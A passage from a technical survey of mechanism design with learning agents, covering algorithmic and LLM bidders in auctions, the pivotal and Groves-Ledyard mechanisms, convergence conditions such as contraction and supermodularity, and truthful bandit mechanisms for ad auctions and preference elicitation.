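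The second-price results don't conflict, because no bidder loses permanently when the bidders have equal values. As Banchio and Skrzypacz point out, a Q-learner that kept losing would eventually learn that a bid of 0.95 is profitable. Even when they started both bidders at 0.4, the bidders in the second-price auction returned to the top bid, given enough experimentation.

The low first-price bids come from how the algorithm learns. Suppose both bidders bid 0.30, and one discovers that 0.35 wins every time. The other starts losing, tries other bids and may also settle on 0.35. Each then wins half the time, as before, but pays more. Neither has updated its estimate of what 0.30 earns since it last made that bid, so 0.30 still looks attractive and both gradually return to it. If the seller reveals the winning bid after each auction, the bidders can work out what every bid would have earned.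 They see that 0.30 would have lost, and prices rise close to the competitive level. Google started giving bidders similar information when it moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

These experiments may have little relevance to current ad markets. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that the bidding systems on the major platforms mostly spread a fixed budget over many auctions, which is a different problem from learning what each bid is worth. The finding that first-price auctions are more vulnerable to low bids may therefore result from the use of Q-learning.

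### Language models that read the rules

A language model can infer from the auction's rules that truthful bidding is safe, so it doesn't need the feedback that the losing bidder lacked. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tests four older models in one-off second-price auctions with three bidders and values from 0 to 49. It compares sealed bids with an ascending clock, where the price rises in steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. The table shows the model's average bid, or drop-out price in the clock auction, minus its value.

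| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Both formats have the same winner and price if everyone bids honestly, but the clock format makes it easier to see that honest bidding is the best strategy. While the price is below a bidder's value, staying in can't lead to a loss as long as the bidder leaves before the price exceeds that value. Prompts that laid out the possible payoffs also roughly halved the errors in sealed bids, but prompts that told the models to think about their opponents' beliefs made their play worse overall.

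More capable models bid close to truthfully. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value in sealed-bid second-price auctions, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid below their values. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found a similar gap between two Llama models under the same truthful mechanism. The older model's winning bid was honest in 1 of 30 runs and the newer model's in all 30, though the outcome was efficient in every run.

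### People and the pivotal mechanism

People tend to make the opposite mistake, bidding too high. In one of the laboratory experiments that Shah and colleagues use as benchmarks, about half of the bids in second-price auctions were truthful and about 40% were too high.

People also struggle with pivotal payments for public projects. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested the mechanism and found far less honest reporting than earlier research had led them to expect. They couldn't explain why, and concluded that the mechanism didn't merit further practical consideration. Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, studied a yes-or-no decision on a project of fixed size. In both experiments, people chose the honest report less than half the time.

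Kawagoe and Mori blame the fact that, in any given situation, some false report does just as well as the truth. In the earlier three-agent project, for example, every report above 20 gives agent 1 the same payoff, so someone in that position can't easily see why they should report their true value of 30. In later experiments, a detailed table of payoffs made people much more honest, while practice at calculating payoffs hardly helped.

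Flat payoffs can also sustain a bad outcome. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both report 0 and agent 3 reports a loss of 60. The project doesn't go ahead, although its total value is 10. Agent 1 could change that only by reporting more than 60, and would then pay 60 for something worth 30 to it. Agent 2 is in the same position, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though no agent reports honestly.

In 2006, Cason and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether such equilibria matter in practice. They compared a pivotal mechanism that has many of them with a Groves mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest reporting. In both, pairs of people played with payoff tables in front of them. Participants reported honestly significantly more often when that was the only equilibrium.

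This property also holds when agents must agree on an estimate and each bears a squared error. Under Groves payments, an agent that misstates its private mean by $d$ in a group of $N$ loses $d^2/N$, whatever the others report. In a group of three, an agent that misstates its mean by 3 loses 3. If agents choose from a fixed list of reports that includes the true one, a mean-based learner will find it. With three or more agents, the payments can also sum to zero in every round. Learning is slower in a large group because the loss is smaller. With 300 agents, the same misstatement loses the agent only 0.03.

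## Can a balanced mechanism be designed so that learning converges?

A designer who requires efficiency and exact budget balance has to give up dominant-strategy truthfulness, except in a few cases such as agreeing on an estimate. One option is a *Nash mechanism*, in which agents send messages that need not describe their types. The outcome is efficient at a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's message is a best response to the others' messages. The agents then have to find that equilibrium.

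### The Groves-Ledyard mechanism

Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, designed a mechanism of this kind for three or more agents who must choose the quantity $y$ of a public good that costs $\kappa$ per unit. Each agent sends one number $m_i$, the amount it wants to add to the others' requests, or subtract from them if the number is negative. The quantity is the sum of the messages, and agent $i$ pays

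$$p_i = \frac{\kappa y}{n} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}(m_i - \mu_i)^2 - \sigma_i^2\right]$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of the others' messages, $\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{j \neq i}(m_j - \mu_i)^2$ is their variance, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Each agent pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty if its message differs from the others' average, minus a rebate that grows with the variance of the others' messages.

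These payments cover the cost exactly, whatever messages the agents send. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared distances of all $n$ messages from their mean. The penalty terms in the brackets and the variances each add up to $nS/(n-1)$, so they cancel and the payments total $\kappa y$.

The quantity is also efficient at any equilibrium. An agent has no reason to change its message only if its marginal value for the good equals its marginal payment:

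$$v_i'(y) = \frac{\kappa}{n} + \gamma\,\frac{n-1}{n}(m_i - \mu_i)$$

The last term is $\gamma$ times the deviation of $m_i$ from the mean of all the messages. These deviations sum to zero, so the marginal values add up to $\kappa$, the cost of one more unit. If the value functions are concave, the quantity is therefore efficient.

Suppose three agents' ideal quantities, after allowing for their cost shares, are 0, 3 and 6, and each loses half the squared distance between its ideal and the actual quantity. The quantity is measured relative to its present level, so it can be negative. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the equilibrium messages are −1, 1 and 3, which give the efficient quantity of 3. The agents pay 3, −6 and 3 on top of their cost shares.

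Agent 1 wanted no change, but it loses 4.5 from the new quantity and also pays 3, so the mechanism violates individual rationality. Some economies have no equilibrium. Groves and Ledyard describe a case where all consumers but one want to spend nearly everything on public goods, and their choices could bankrupt the remaining consumer.

### Searching for the equilibrium

An agent must know about the others' types to work out its equilibrium message. For example, if agent 1's ideal were −3 instead of 0, agent 3 would have to send 3.33 instead of 3. Agents that know only their own preferences therefore have to play repeatedly and adjust. Groves and Ledyard did not suggest using their mechanism directly, and called an explicit adjustment process the logical next step.

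The simplest process is for each agent to send the best response to the previous round's messages. In the example, if agent $i$'s ideal is $\theta_i$, its best response is

$$m_i = \frac{3\theta_i + (\gamma - 3)\sum_{j \neq i} m_j}{3 + 2\gamma}$$

Adding up the three best responses shows that each round multiplies the gap between the quantity and 3 by $2(\gamma-3)/(3+2\gamma)$. This factor is −1.25 for $\gamma = 0.5$, −0.5 for $\gamma = 1.5$ and 0.4 for $\gamma = 6$. If all messages start at 0, the quantity develops as follows:

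| Round | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1.5$ | $\gamma = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.75 | 4.50 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −1.69 | 2.25 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 8.86 | 3.38 | 2.81 |
| 4 | −4.32 | 2.81 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 12.16 | 3.09 | 2.97 |

All three versions have an efficient, balanced equilibrium, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ the agents move away from it. When the quantity is too low, they all raise their requests at once and overshoot. A larger $\gamma$ makes it more expensive to depart from the others' average, so the agents adjust their requests less.

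At $\gamma = 3$, the others' messages drop out of the formula, so each agent's best message is a third of its ideal. The payments are then the balanced Groves payments of the quadratic case. To find this $\gamma$, the designer must know how strongly agents mind departures from their ideals. If some mind more than others, no single $\gamma$ makes the others' messages drop out for every agent, but the mechanism still balances the budget and its equilibrium is still efficient.

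### Contraction and supermodularity

Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, look for mechanisms that converge under many kinds of learning. They require best responses to form a *contraction*, meaning that the best responses to any two sets of messages are closer together than the messages themselves, by at least some fixed factor. A sufficient test is to add up, for each agent, how much its best response moves when each of the others' messages changes by one unit, ignoring signs. If the total always stays below some fixed number less than 1, the best responses form a contraction. In the example, this requires $\gamma > 0.75$.

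A contraction has exactly one equilibrium, and Healy and Mathevet prove that every *adaptive best-response* learner converges to it. Such a learner eventually ignores old rounds, and recent play limits how far its messages can be from equilibrium. If the farthest recent messages were at distance d from equilibrium, its next message is no farther away than the farthest best response to any messages within d. Examples include agents who best respond to the last round or to an average of the last few. The no-regret bidders of the previous section don't qualify, because they keep some probability on every bid.

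Convergence may require a further condition when agents respond to the whole record of past play, weighing each message by how often it occurred. Healy and Mathevet give a two-player game in which the best response to any known message is half of it, so players who respond only to the last round converge to 0. But sending 1 earns almost the maximum payoff against any message, so a player unsure what the other will do may prefer 1, and play may never settle at 0. Payoffs that are concave in an agent's own message rule this out.

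The older condition is that the game is *supermodular*. Agents' messages must lie in a bounded range, and when one agent raises its message, the others must want to raise theirs too. If a message contains several numbers, raising one must never make raising another less attractive. Milgrom and Roberts proved in 1990 that play then ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria, provided agents avoid messages that do worse than some alternative against everything in recent play. If there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it.

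When there are several equilibria, the guarantee can be uninformative. In another of Healy and Mathevet's examples, two players choose numbers between −100 and 100, and each one's best response is twice the other's number. The game is supermodular, but the corners (−100, −100) and (100, 100) are both equilibria, so the theorem guarantees only that play will end up between −100 and 100. Play actually moves away from the middle to a corner, and without the bounds it would diverge. Healy and Mathevet also construct a mechanism with unbounded messages and upward-sloping best responses whose only equilibrium is efficient. In their simulation with four agents, messages that started within 0.25 of that equilibrium were more than 500 away by the eighth round.

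In 2002, Chen designed a family of public-goods mechanisms that are supermodular except that their messages are unbounded. Van Essen later showed that the parameter values Chen recommended also make best responses a contraction, so these mechanisms are stable even though their messages are unbounded. Mathevet's 2010 supermodular mechanisms can have several equilibria, but they make the range between them as small as possible in settings where agents share beliefs about types.

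In the Groves-Ledyard example, best responses form a contraction above $\gamma = 0.75$ but slope upwards only from $\gamma = 3$, so a designer who insists on supermodularity sets a higher penalty than stability requires. Some learning rules converge even when the contraction condition fails. At $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, agents who respond to the average of the last two rounds converge because averaging dampens the overshooting. When the condition holds, however, the designer does not need to know how the agents learn.

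Large groups are harder to stabilise. *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) suggests that a group with many members may be unable to reach the equilibrium in practice. For agents with the same losses as in the example, the contraction threshold is $n(n-2)/(2(n-1))$, or about 50 for 100 agents. With a penalty that high, an agent gains little by correcting a mistake. If everyone sends the same message and the quantity differs from an agent's ideal by $d$, that agent can gain at most about $d^2/100$ by changing its message, compared with $d^2/4$ for three agents with $\gamma = 1.5$.

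### A second number in each message

Healy and Mathevet also want nobody to lose by taking part. They aim for *Lindahl* outcomes, where each agent pays a personal price per unit equal to its marginal value. They prove that, under some smoothness and variety conditions, no mechanism in which each agent reports a single number can both reach these outcomes and make the best-response map a contraction.

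In their own mechanism, the agents sit in a circle, and each sends two numbers, a request and a guess about the next agent's request. The quantity is the average request. An agent's price rises with how far the previous agent's guess about its request exceeds the other agents' average request, and agents pay penalties for wrong guesses. At equilibrium the guesses are right, so agents who ask for more face higher prices. But no agent's price depends on its own message, so each agent takes its price as given. With five or more agents, extra terms in each agent's payment, which depend only on the other agents' messages, balance the budget in every round.

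The guarantee requires quasilinear utility, and the designer has to know a number $\eta$ such that the second derivative of every agent's value function lies between $-\eta$ and $-1/\eta$. A wider range requires steeper prices and penalties. Some restriction on preferences is unavoidable, because results by Jordan and Kim imply that no well-behaved mechanism of this kind is stable for all preferences.

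### Messages that pass only between neighbours

In the mechanisms described so far, each agent's payment depends on messages from the whole group. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) assumes that agents hear only from their neighbours in a network. It presents one mechanism for sharing resources and another for choosing a public good.

Suppose three agents share 3 units of a resource. Their ideal amounts are 3, 2 and 1, and each loses utility equal to the squared difference between its share and its ideal. The efficient shares are 2, 1 and 0, at which everyone's marginal value is 2. At equilibrium, each agent pays 2 per unit for anything above an equal share of 1 unit and receives 2 per unit for anything below it. Agent 1 therefore pays 2, agent 2 pays nothing and agent 3 receives 2. The payments sum to zero because the differences from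 an equal share sum to zero.

To calculate such a price, an agent needs to know the demand of agents it never hears from. Each message therefore contains the agent's own demand and an estimate of every agent's demand, including its own. If A hears B and B hears C, A copies B's estimate of C's demand. Agents pay the squared error of their copies, which gives them a reason to pass the information on accurately. An agent's price depends only on its neighbours' messages, so it can't change its own price within the round.

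Each copy is the original multiplied by a factor $\xi$ just below 1, and the formulas for shares and prices undo this shrinking. The factor helps make best responses a contraction. Sinha and Anastasopoulos prove that each mechanism has a single equilibrium, which is efficient and budget-balanced, and that all adaptive best-response learners converge to it. The public-good mechanism is also supermodular, but the resource-sharing mechanism is not.

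The proof assumes that:

- values are quasilinear and strictly concave, with second derivatives between $-\eta$ and $-1/\eta$ for some $\eta$ that the designer knows (when there is a single good)
- information can travel from any agent to any other through the network
- agents send best responses to what they have seen, and no limits on individual shares get in the way.

With $N$ agents, each message contains $N+1$ numbers per resource, compared with one number in the Groves-Ledyard mechanism and two in Healy and Mathevet's. In simulations with 31 agents, each agent sent 32 numbers per round. Messages converged at an exponential rate, and faster in a densely connected network than in a tree. For the resource problem on the tree, $\xi$ was about 0.9998, so the contraction argument guarantees only about a 0.02% reduction in the largest error per round. At that rate, halving the error would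 take about 3,800 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, so actual convergence can be faster.

### Five mechanisms in the laboratory

*Learning dynamics for mechanism design* (Healy, 2006) compared five mechanisms for choosing how much of a public good to provide. Each group of five students played one mechanism for 50 rounds, with four groups per mechanism. Students knew only their own preferences. The good cost 100 per unit, and the efficient quantity was 4.81.

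| Mechanism | Quantity at equilibrium | Budget | Did play converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | 1 | Balanced | Yes, close to equilibrium |
| Equal shares of the cost | 6 | Balanced | Not consistently |
| Groves-Ledyard, $\gamma = 100$ | 4.81 | Balanced | Yes, close to equilibrium |
| Walker | 4.81 | Balanced | Not consistently |
| VCG | 4.81 | Surplus | Mostly to near-equilibria, often with false reports |

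Walker's 1981 mechanism was designed to reach Lindahl outcomes. Like Groves and Ledyard's, it adds up the messages, but it charges each agent a personal price that depends on its two neighbours' messages. At equilibrium it is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than without the public good. However, it is unstable, because if all five messages are 1 too high, the best responses are 4 too low. Building nothing would have given the groups 71% of the maximum possible total. Under Walker's mechanism, their average result was not significantly better than that in 38 of the 50 rounds, and significantly worse in 4.

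With the preferences in the experiment, the Groves-Ledyard mechanism passes the contraction test above $\gamma = 30$ and is supermodular above 80, so it meets both conditions at 100. Healy and Mathevet report that in other experiments with similar preferences, groups didn't converge at $\gamma = 1$, converged very slowly at 10 and converged rapidly at 30 and above. Chen and Tang, who ran one of these experiments for *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, conclude that designing a mechanism to be incentive compatible and budget balanced in theory doesn't guarantee that it will be either in a dynamic process with real people.

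Healy also tested how the students learned, comparing rules in which each student responds to the average of the last 1 to 10 rounds. The five-round rule fitted best, and outside the VCG sessions it predicted behaviour better overall than the equilibrium did. It is one of the adaptive best-response rules that the contraction theorem covers.

The VCG mechanism was the most efficient of the five, followed by Groves-Ledyard. Only 54% of VCG reports were fully honest, and none of the 200 rounds had all five members of a group reporting honestly. But most of the false reports were close to best responses, so the quantity stayed near the optimum. With these preferences, the surplus cost the group less than 1% of the possible total at equilibrium, so it mattered little. Healy warns that the ranking could change with other preferences, and exact balance would be worth more where VCG payments are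 larger.

### Budgets before equilibrium

A mechanism that balances only at equilibrium can run a surplus or a deficit for as long as the agents are learning. Gavan and Penta (2025) note that the standard theory of such mechanisms does not restrict the outcomes that deviations may produce, which is a serious omission when agents start away from equilibrium. In Sinha and Anastasopoulos's mechanisms, the penalties for inaccurate copies can push the budget out of balance in early rounds, and the shares may not add up to the amount available until the copies are accurate.

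Healy and Mathevet point out that later deficits need not offset early surpluses, and that the total imbalance depends on the agents' starting point and path. They also cite experiments in which Chen's mechanism performed worse than two others that had smaller penalties and imbalances out of equilibrium. The Groves-Ledyard and Walker mechanisms avoid the problem because they balance the budget for all messages. Sinha and Anastasopoulos suggest adjusting the payments in their own mechanism to do the same, but leave this to future work.

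### Steering the others

All these convergence results assume that agents are myopic. An agent that considers how its message will affect later rounds can exploit this. In the three-agent example with $\gamma = 1.5$, agent 3 sends 3 at equilibrium, loses 4.5 from the quantity and pays 3, a total of 7.5 per round. Suppose it switches to 2 and stays there while the others keep sending best responses:

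| | Agent 3's message | Quantity | Loss from quantity | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3 | 3 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 7.50 |
| First round after the switch | 2 | 2 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 8.50 |
| Second round | 2 | 2.5 | 6.13 | 0.03 | 6.16 |
| Long run | 2 | 2.4 | 6.48 | 0.12 | 6.60 |

Agent 3 gives up 1 in the first round, gains back more than that in the second and saves 0.9 in every round after that. The budget still balances, but the group's total loss from the quantity rises from 9 to 9.54. Stability makes this strategy easier, because agent 3 can count on the others to settle into a response to whatever message it chooses.

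With $\gamma = 6$, the others raise their messages when agent 3 does, so agent 3 gains by sending a message above its equilibrium level rather than below it. In Sinha and Anastasopoulos's mechanism for sharing resources, a patient agent can understate its demand and wait for its neighbours to copy the lower figure, which reduces its price in later rounds. Setting $\gamma = 3$ in the three-agent example removes agent 3's incentive to deviate from equilibrium, because the others then ignore its message, but this is the only setting at which each agent already had a dominant strategy.

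## What does truthfulness cost when values must be learned from data?

Agents in the Groves-Ledyard mechanism and its successors have to search for an equilibrium, but each knows its own preferences from the start. Often, though, values have to be learned from experience. A company renting computing power may learn what a faster service is worth only by using it, and a website can't tell how often people will click on an ad until it has shown the ad. The dynamic pivot mechanism handles such learning only if everyone knows the relevant probabilities in advance.

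Without those probabilities, the centre faces a *multi-armed bandit* problem. In each round it picks one of several options and gets noisy feedback about that option alone. It has to split its rounds between *exploration*, trying options to learn about them, and *exploitation*, using the one that looks best. *Regret* is the total value lost over $T$ rounds compared with always choosing the best option. Good bandit algorithms keep regret to about $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 1,000 over a million rounds. If the centre must also charge the right VCG payments, or make honesty a dominant strategy, regret usually rises to about $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000.

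### Why VCG prices are expensive to learn

An agent's VCG payment is the best total value the others could have reached without the agent, minus the total value they get now. By running the mechanism, the centre learns what the others get now, but it must try outcomes it would otherwise avoid to learn what they could have had without the agent.

Suppose three teams share a computer cluster. The best setting is worth 0.5 per round to each team, for a total of 1.5. For each team, another setting shuts that team out and is worth either 0.50 or 0.51 to each of the other two. Each of these settings totals at most 1.02, so a centre trying only to maximise total value could drop them after a few tries. But team 1's payment depends on the value of the setting that shuts it out. Without team 1, the other two would get a total of either 1.00 or 1.02, compared with 1.00 now, so team 1 should pay either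 0 or 0.02.

If the feedback has a standard deviation of 1, telling 0.50 from 0.51 takes roughly 10,000 tests, and each one loses the group about 0.5. If the centre doesn't run these tests, any price it picks will be wrong by at least 0.01 in one of the two cases, which adds up to 10,000 over a million rounds.

Detecting a difference of $\delta$ generally takes about $1/\delta^2$ tries. If each try incurs a fixed loss, the total loss from searching is about $1/\delta^2$, while the loss from missing the difference is $\delta T$. The worst case for the centre is when the two are equal, at $\delta = T^{-1/3}$, where each is $T^{2/3}$. An ordinary bandit problem is easier because trying an option that is worse by $\delta$ loses only $\delta$. The loss from searching is then about $1/\delta$, which equals $\delta T$ at $\delta = T^{-1/2}$, where the loss is only $\sqrt{T}$.

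### Regret for society, agents and seller

*VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) proves that this loss is unavoidable, using a larger version of the cluster example. In its model, the centre is a seller that chooses an outcome and sets prices in every round. Each agent then experiences a noisy reward and reports it, honestly or not. The agents' average values stay the same throughout.

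Kandasamy and colleagues measure regret against a VCG mechanism that knows all the values. Society's regret is the shortfall in total value, while the regret of the seller or an agent is the shortfall in its own utility. Payments only transfer money between the seller and the agents, so their regrets add up to society's. A seller could avoid regret by overcharging, but that would increase the agents' regret.

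They therefore focus on the largest of three quantities: the seller's regret, the agents' combined regret, and $n$ times society's regret, where $n$ is the number of agents. They prove that for any algorithm there is a problem in which this is at least

$$\frac{(n-1)^{4/3}\,T^{2/3}}{50}$$

once $T$ is at least $128n$. The proof assumes that every agent is honest, so this is the cost of learning VCG prices, before anyone has tried to manipulate them.

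### Two ways to use the reports

Kandasamy and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate. It works in stages, each beginning with $K$ free exploration rounds in which every agent tries every option. In stage $q$, the centre then uses its estimates to choose outcomes and charge VCG prices for about $\tfrac{5}{6}K\sqrt{q}$ rounds. Exploration becomes rarer as the estimates improve. If $K$ is 10, exploration takes up about 3% of the first million rounds.

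In the *explore-then-commit* version, the centre ignores reports from outside the exploration rounds, so an agent's reports can't affect which data the centre collects later. The *optimistic* version uses every report and picks the outcome with the highest total value that the data make plausible. This wastes less information, but a false report can change what the other agents experience next, and so change the estimates behind the liar's $h_i$.

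| | Explore-then-commit | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Most an agent can expect to gain by lying | $T^{2/3}$, whatever the others do | $nT^{2/3}$, if the others are honest |
| Most an honest agent can expect to lose by taking part | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Largest of the three regret measures | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of options, and the second row assumes that the seller resolves uncertainty about prices in the agents' favor. In a simulation with ten agents competing for one item over 3,000 rounds, the optimistic version had lower regret throughout.

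Even under explore-then-commit, an agent might gain by lying, because honest reports give the centre only a noisy estimate of the agent's value, and the centre may therefore miss the best outcome. An agent that already knows its values can submit them at the start, and under explore-then-commit it then has no reason to lie.

Kandasamy and colleagues call their algorithm asymptotically truthful (or, for the optimistic version, asymptotically Nash incentive compatible) because an agent's average gain from lying shrinks to zero, though the bound on the total gain keeps growing. Over a million rounds, the bound is of the order of 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Tanaka and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, in which the total gain itself vanishes. Kandasamy and colleagues argue that agents will often be honest if lying gains them very little, especially when they don't know their own values.

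### Exact honesty in ad auctions

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, are less comfortable with approximate honesty, because an agent may lie even for a small gain, and if others expect it to, they may have more reason to lie too. They require exact honesty in a simpler problem, where advertisers compete for a single ad slot. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but nobody knows how often people will click on each ad. The website can count clicks itself, so advertisers can lie only in their bids.

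A simple explore-then-commit auction is exactly truthful here. The website first shows every ad equally often for free, then fixes its estimates of the click rates. Suppose it estimates 10% for ad A and 6% for ad B, and the advertisers bid 2 and 3 per click. A's bid is worth 0.20 per showing and B's is worth 0.18, so A wins and pays $0.18/0.10 = 1.80$ per click, the lowest bid that would still have won. If the estimates are wrong, the wrong ad may win, but neither advertiser can gain by lying, because no bid can change the estimates.

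The auction's regret is about $T^{2/3}$. Better bandit algorithms keep learning from every click, but they can make truthful prices impossible to calculate. Suppose an algorithm shows A's ad in both rounds if A bids more than 2, and otherwise shows B's ad in round 1. If B's ad gets a click, A must bid more than 1.50 to win round 2. If it doesn't, A must bid more than 0.50.

Now suppose A bids 3 and wins both rounds. The price of a click in round 2 must be the lowest bid with which A would still have won that round, to make honesty a dominant strategy whatever people click on. That price is 1.50 if people would have clicked on B's ad in round 1, and 0.50 if they wouldn't. Nobody knows which price is right, because the website showed A's ad in round 1.

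Babaioff and colleagues call this the "informational obstacle". They prove that with two advertisers, a deterministic truthful mechanism must separate exploration from exploitation, meaning that if a click in some round can affect later choices, the bids can't affect which ad appears in that round. (The theorem assumes, among other things, that only the ratio of the bids matters.) Each round of exploration therefore causes a fixed loss even when the ads are almost equally good, which leads to $T^{2/3}$ by the same arithmetic as before. With more than two advertisers, the lower bound needs the extra assumption that changing one advertiser's bid never moves a slot from one rival to another.

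Requiring truthfulness adds even more regret when the best ad is clearly better than the rest. An ordinary bandit algorithm's regret then grows only with the logarithm of $T$, while a truthful mechanism tuned to the $T^{2/3}$ worst case still loses nearly $T^{2/3}$.

Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, independently found the same rate for revenue loss, measured against a second-price auction that knows the click rates. Their "price of truthfulness" is the extra factor of $T^{1/6}$ over ordinary bandit algorithms, which is 10 for a million rounds. Their lower bound holds even if the auction is not truthful for a small fraction of possible click patterns. They also show that the free rounds are necessary. Because advertisers might try to bid only in those rounds, Devanur and Kakade suggest choosing them at random.

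### Getting back to the faster rate

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) gets around the obstacle by occasionally running the algorithm on a lower bid. The mechanism then doesn't have to calculate what would have happened under that bid.

For example, suppose an advertiser bids 10 against a rival's 4 in a simple auction, where the right price is 4. With probability 99%, the mechanism keeps the bid and charges the full 10. With probability 1%, it replaces the bid with a random one between 0 and 10. The new bid wins about 60% of the time, and when it does, the mechanism charges 10 but gives a rebate of 1,000. The average payment is $0.99 \times 10 - 0.006 \times 990$, or about 4.

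The method works for any algorithm that never gives an advertiser fewer clicks for a higher bid. The paper supplies one with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, so a randomized mechanism can be truthful without a larger loss of total value. Bidding truthfully is then an advertiser's best strategy on average over the mechanism's random choices, whatever people click on. A truthful advertiser never loses money by taking part, but its payments vary enormously. Rarer replacements bring the results closer to the original algorithm's but make the rebates larger. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no general method of this kind has a better worst-case trade-off.

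The same method helps in auctions that sell several ad slots at once. According to *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010), errors in estimated click rates can make VCG prices untruthful there, and random rebates can restore truthfulness.

One can also weaken the honesty requirement. If honest bidding only has to be the best strategy on average over the clicks, almost any reasonable bandit algorithm can be made truthful, though again with extremely variable payments. If advertisers care only about the current round, the mechanism in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Liaw and Zhou, 2024) keeps the revenue loss to about $\sqrt{T}$ while learning from every click.

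All of this is consistent with the lower bound from Kandasamy and colleagues. The randomized mechanism has low regret for society, but its guarantee doesn't cover how the gains are split between the seller and the agents.

### Asking for preferences instead of numbers

People may struggle to put a number on an outcome even after experiencing it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers households that a grid operator pays to shift their electricity use. Each household compares pairs of schedules and says which it prefers. The answers are noisy, but they are more reliable when the schedules differ more in cost to the household. A household picks the lower-cost schedule 73% of the time if the costs differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

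The operator assumes that each household's cost depends on $d$ unknown numbers, which it estimates from $K$ comparisons. It chooses the most informative comparisons in advance, then uses the estimated costs to calculate the VCG schedule and payments.

The possible gain from lying is at most the error in the household's own estimated costs. Let $c$ be a household's true cost and $\hat c$ the cost the operator would estimate from honest answers. Let $V(x)$ be the estimated total cost to the others of schedule $x$. Under VCG payments, the household does best when $V(x) + c(x)$ is lowest, but if it answers honestly, the operator minimises $V(x) + \hat c(x)$. Suppose honest answers lead to schedule $a$ and lying leads to $b$. Since the operator prefers $a$ given honest answers, $V(a) + \hat c(a) \le V(b) + \hat c(b)$. The gain from lying is therefore

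$$\bigl[V(a) + c(a)\bigr] - \bigl[V(b) + c(b)\bigr] \;\le\; \bigl[c(a) - c(b)\bigr] - \bigl[\hat c(a) - \hat c(b)\bigr]$$

If $a$ costs the household 3 more than $b$, but the operator would estimate a difference of 2.8, the household can gain at most 0.2 by lying. Errors in the other households' estimated costs don't affect this limit, because the operator uses the same estimates to set both the schedule and the payment.

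Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this error is at most about $d/\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, a household could gain up to 0.22 by exaggerating its costs if the operator paid each household its estimated cost. Under VCG payments, none of the lies they tested gained more than 0.03.

The repeated-play version uses the same stages as Kandasamy and colleagues' algorithm. By round $t$, the operator has asked about $t^{2/3}$ questions, so the possible gain from lying in that round is about $1/\sqrt{t^{2/3}} = t^{-1/3}$, which adds up to about $1.5\,T^{2/3}$ over all $T$ rounds. Lying gains nothing during exploration, when the questions and payments are fixed. However, the proof holds the other households' answers constant, so it doesn't cover households that change their answers in response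 to the schedules and payments they see.

### What happens to the budget

None of these mechanisms balances the budget. Landolt and colleagues list this among the limitations of VCG payments and leave alternatives to future work. Their exploration rounds also increase the operator's expenses, because it pays each household enough per comparison to cover the highest possible costs. The total paid in these rounds grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$.

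Kandasamy and colleagues' regret bounds imply that average payments approach those of the exact VCG mechanism, and so does any surplus or deficit. Until then, estimation errors can create a separate imbalance. Suppose the exact payments in the cluster example are all zero, and each estimated value could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction. If the seller resolves this uncertainty in the teams' favor, it calculates each team's payment using a low estimate of the value the others could have had without that team and a high estimate of the value they get now. Each payment is then $0.90 - 1.10 = -0.20$, so the seller pays out 0.60 in total. If the seller resolves the uncertainty in its own favor, it collects 0.60 instead.

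When three or more agents have to agree on an estimate, the balanced payments sum to zero even if the centre has the agents' private means wrong. For example, if the true means are 0, 3 and 6 but the centre estimates the last as 4.5, the payments are 2.75, −3.25 and 0.50. The centre also doesn't have to try bad outcomes to calculate the payments, because it already knows the form of each agent's cost and needs only the means.

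## Can distributed gradient descent be truthful, balanced and convergent at once?

Agents who train a neural network together, unlike those who only have to agree on an estimate, have no simple cost formula to report and can change their behaviour in any of thousands of rounds. Zhong and Angeli's VCG scheme works with gradient algorithms, but it needs a central authority and doesn't balance the budget. Several other schemes give up Groves payments and instead charge agents whose updates look unusual.

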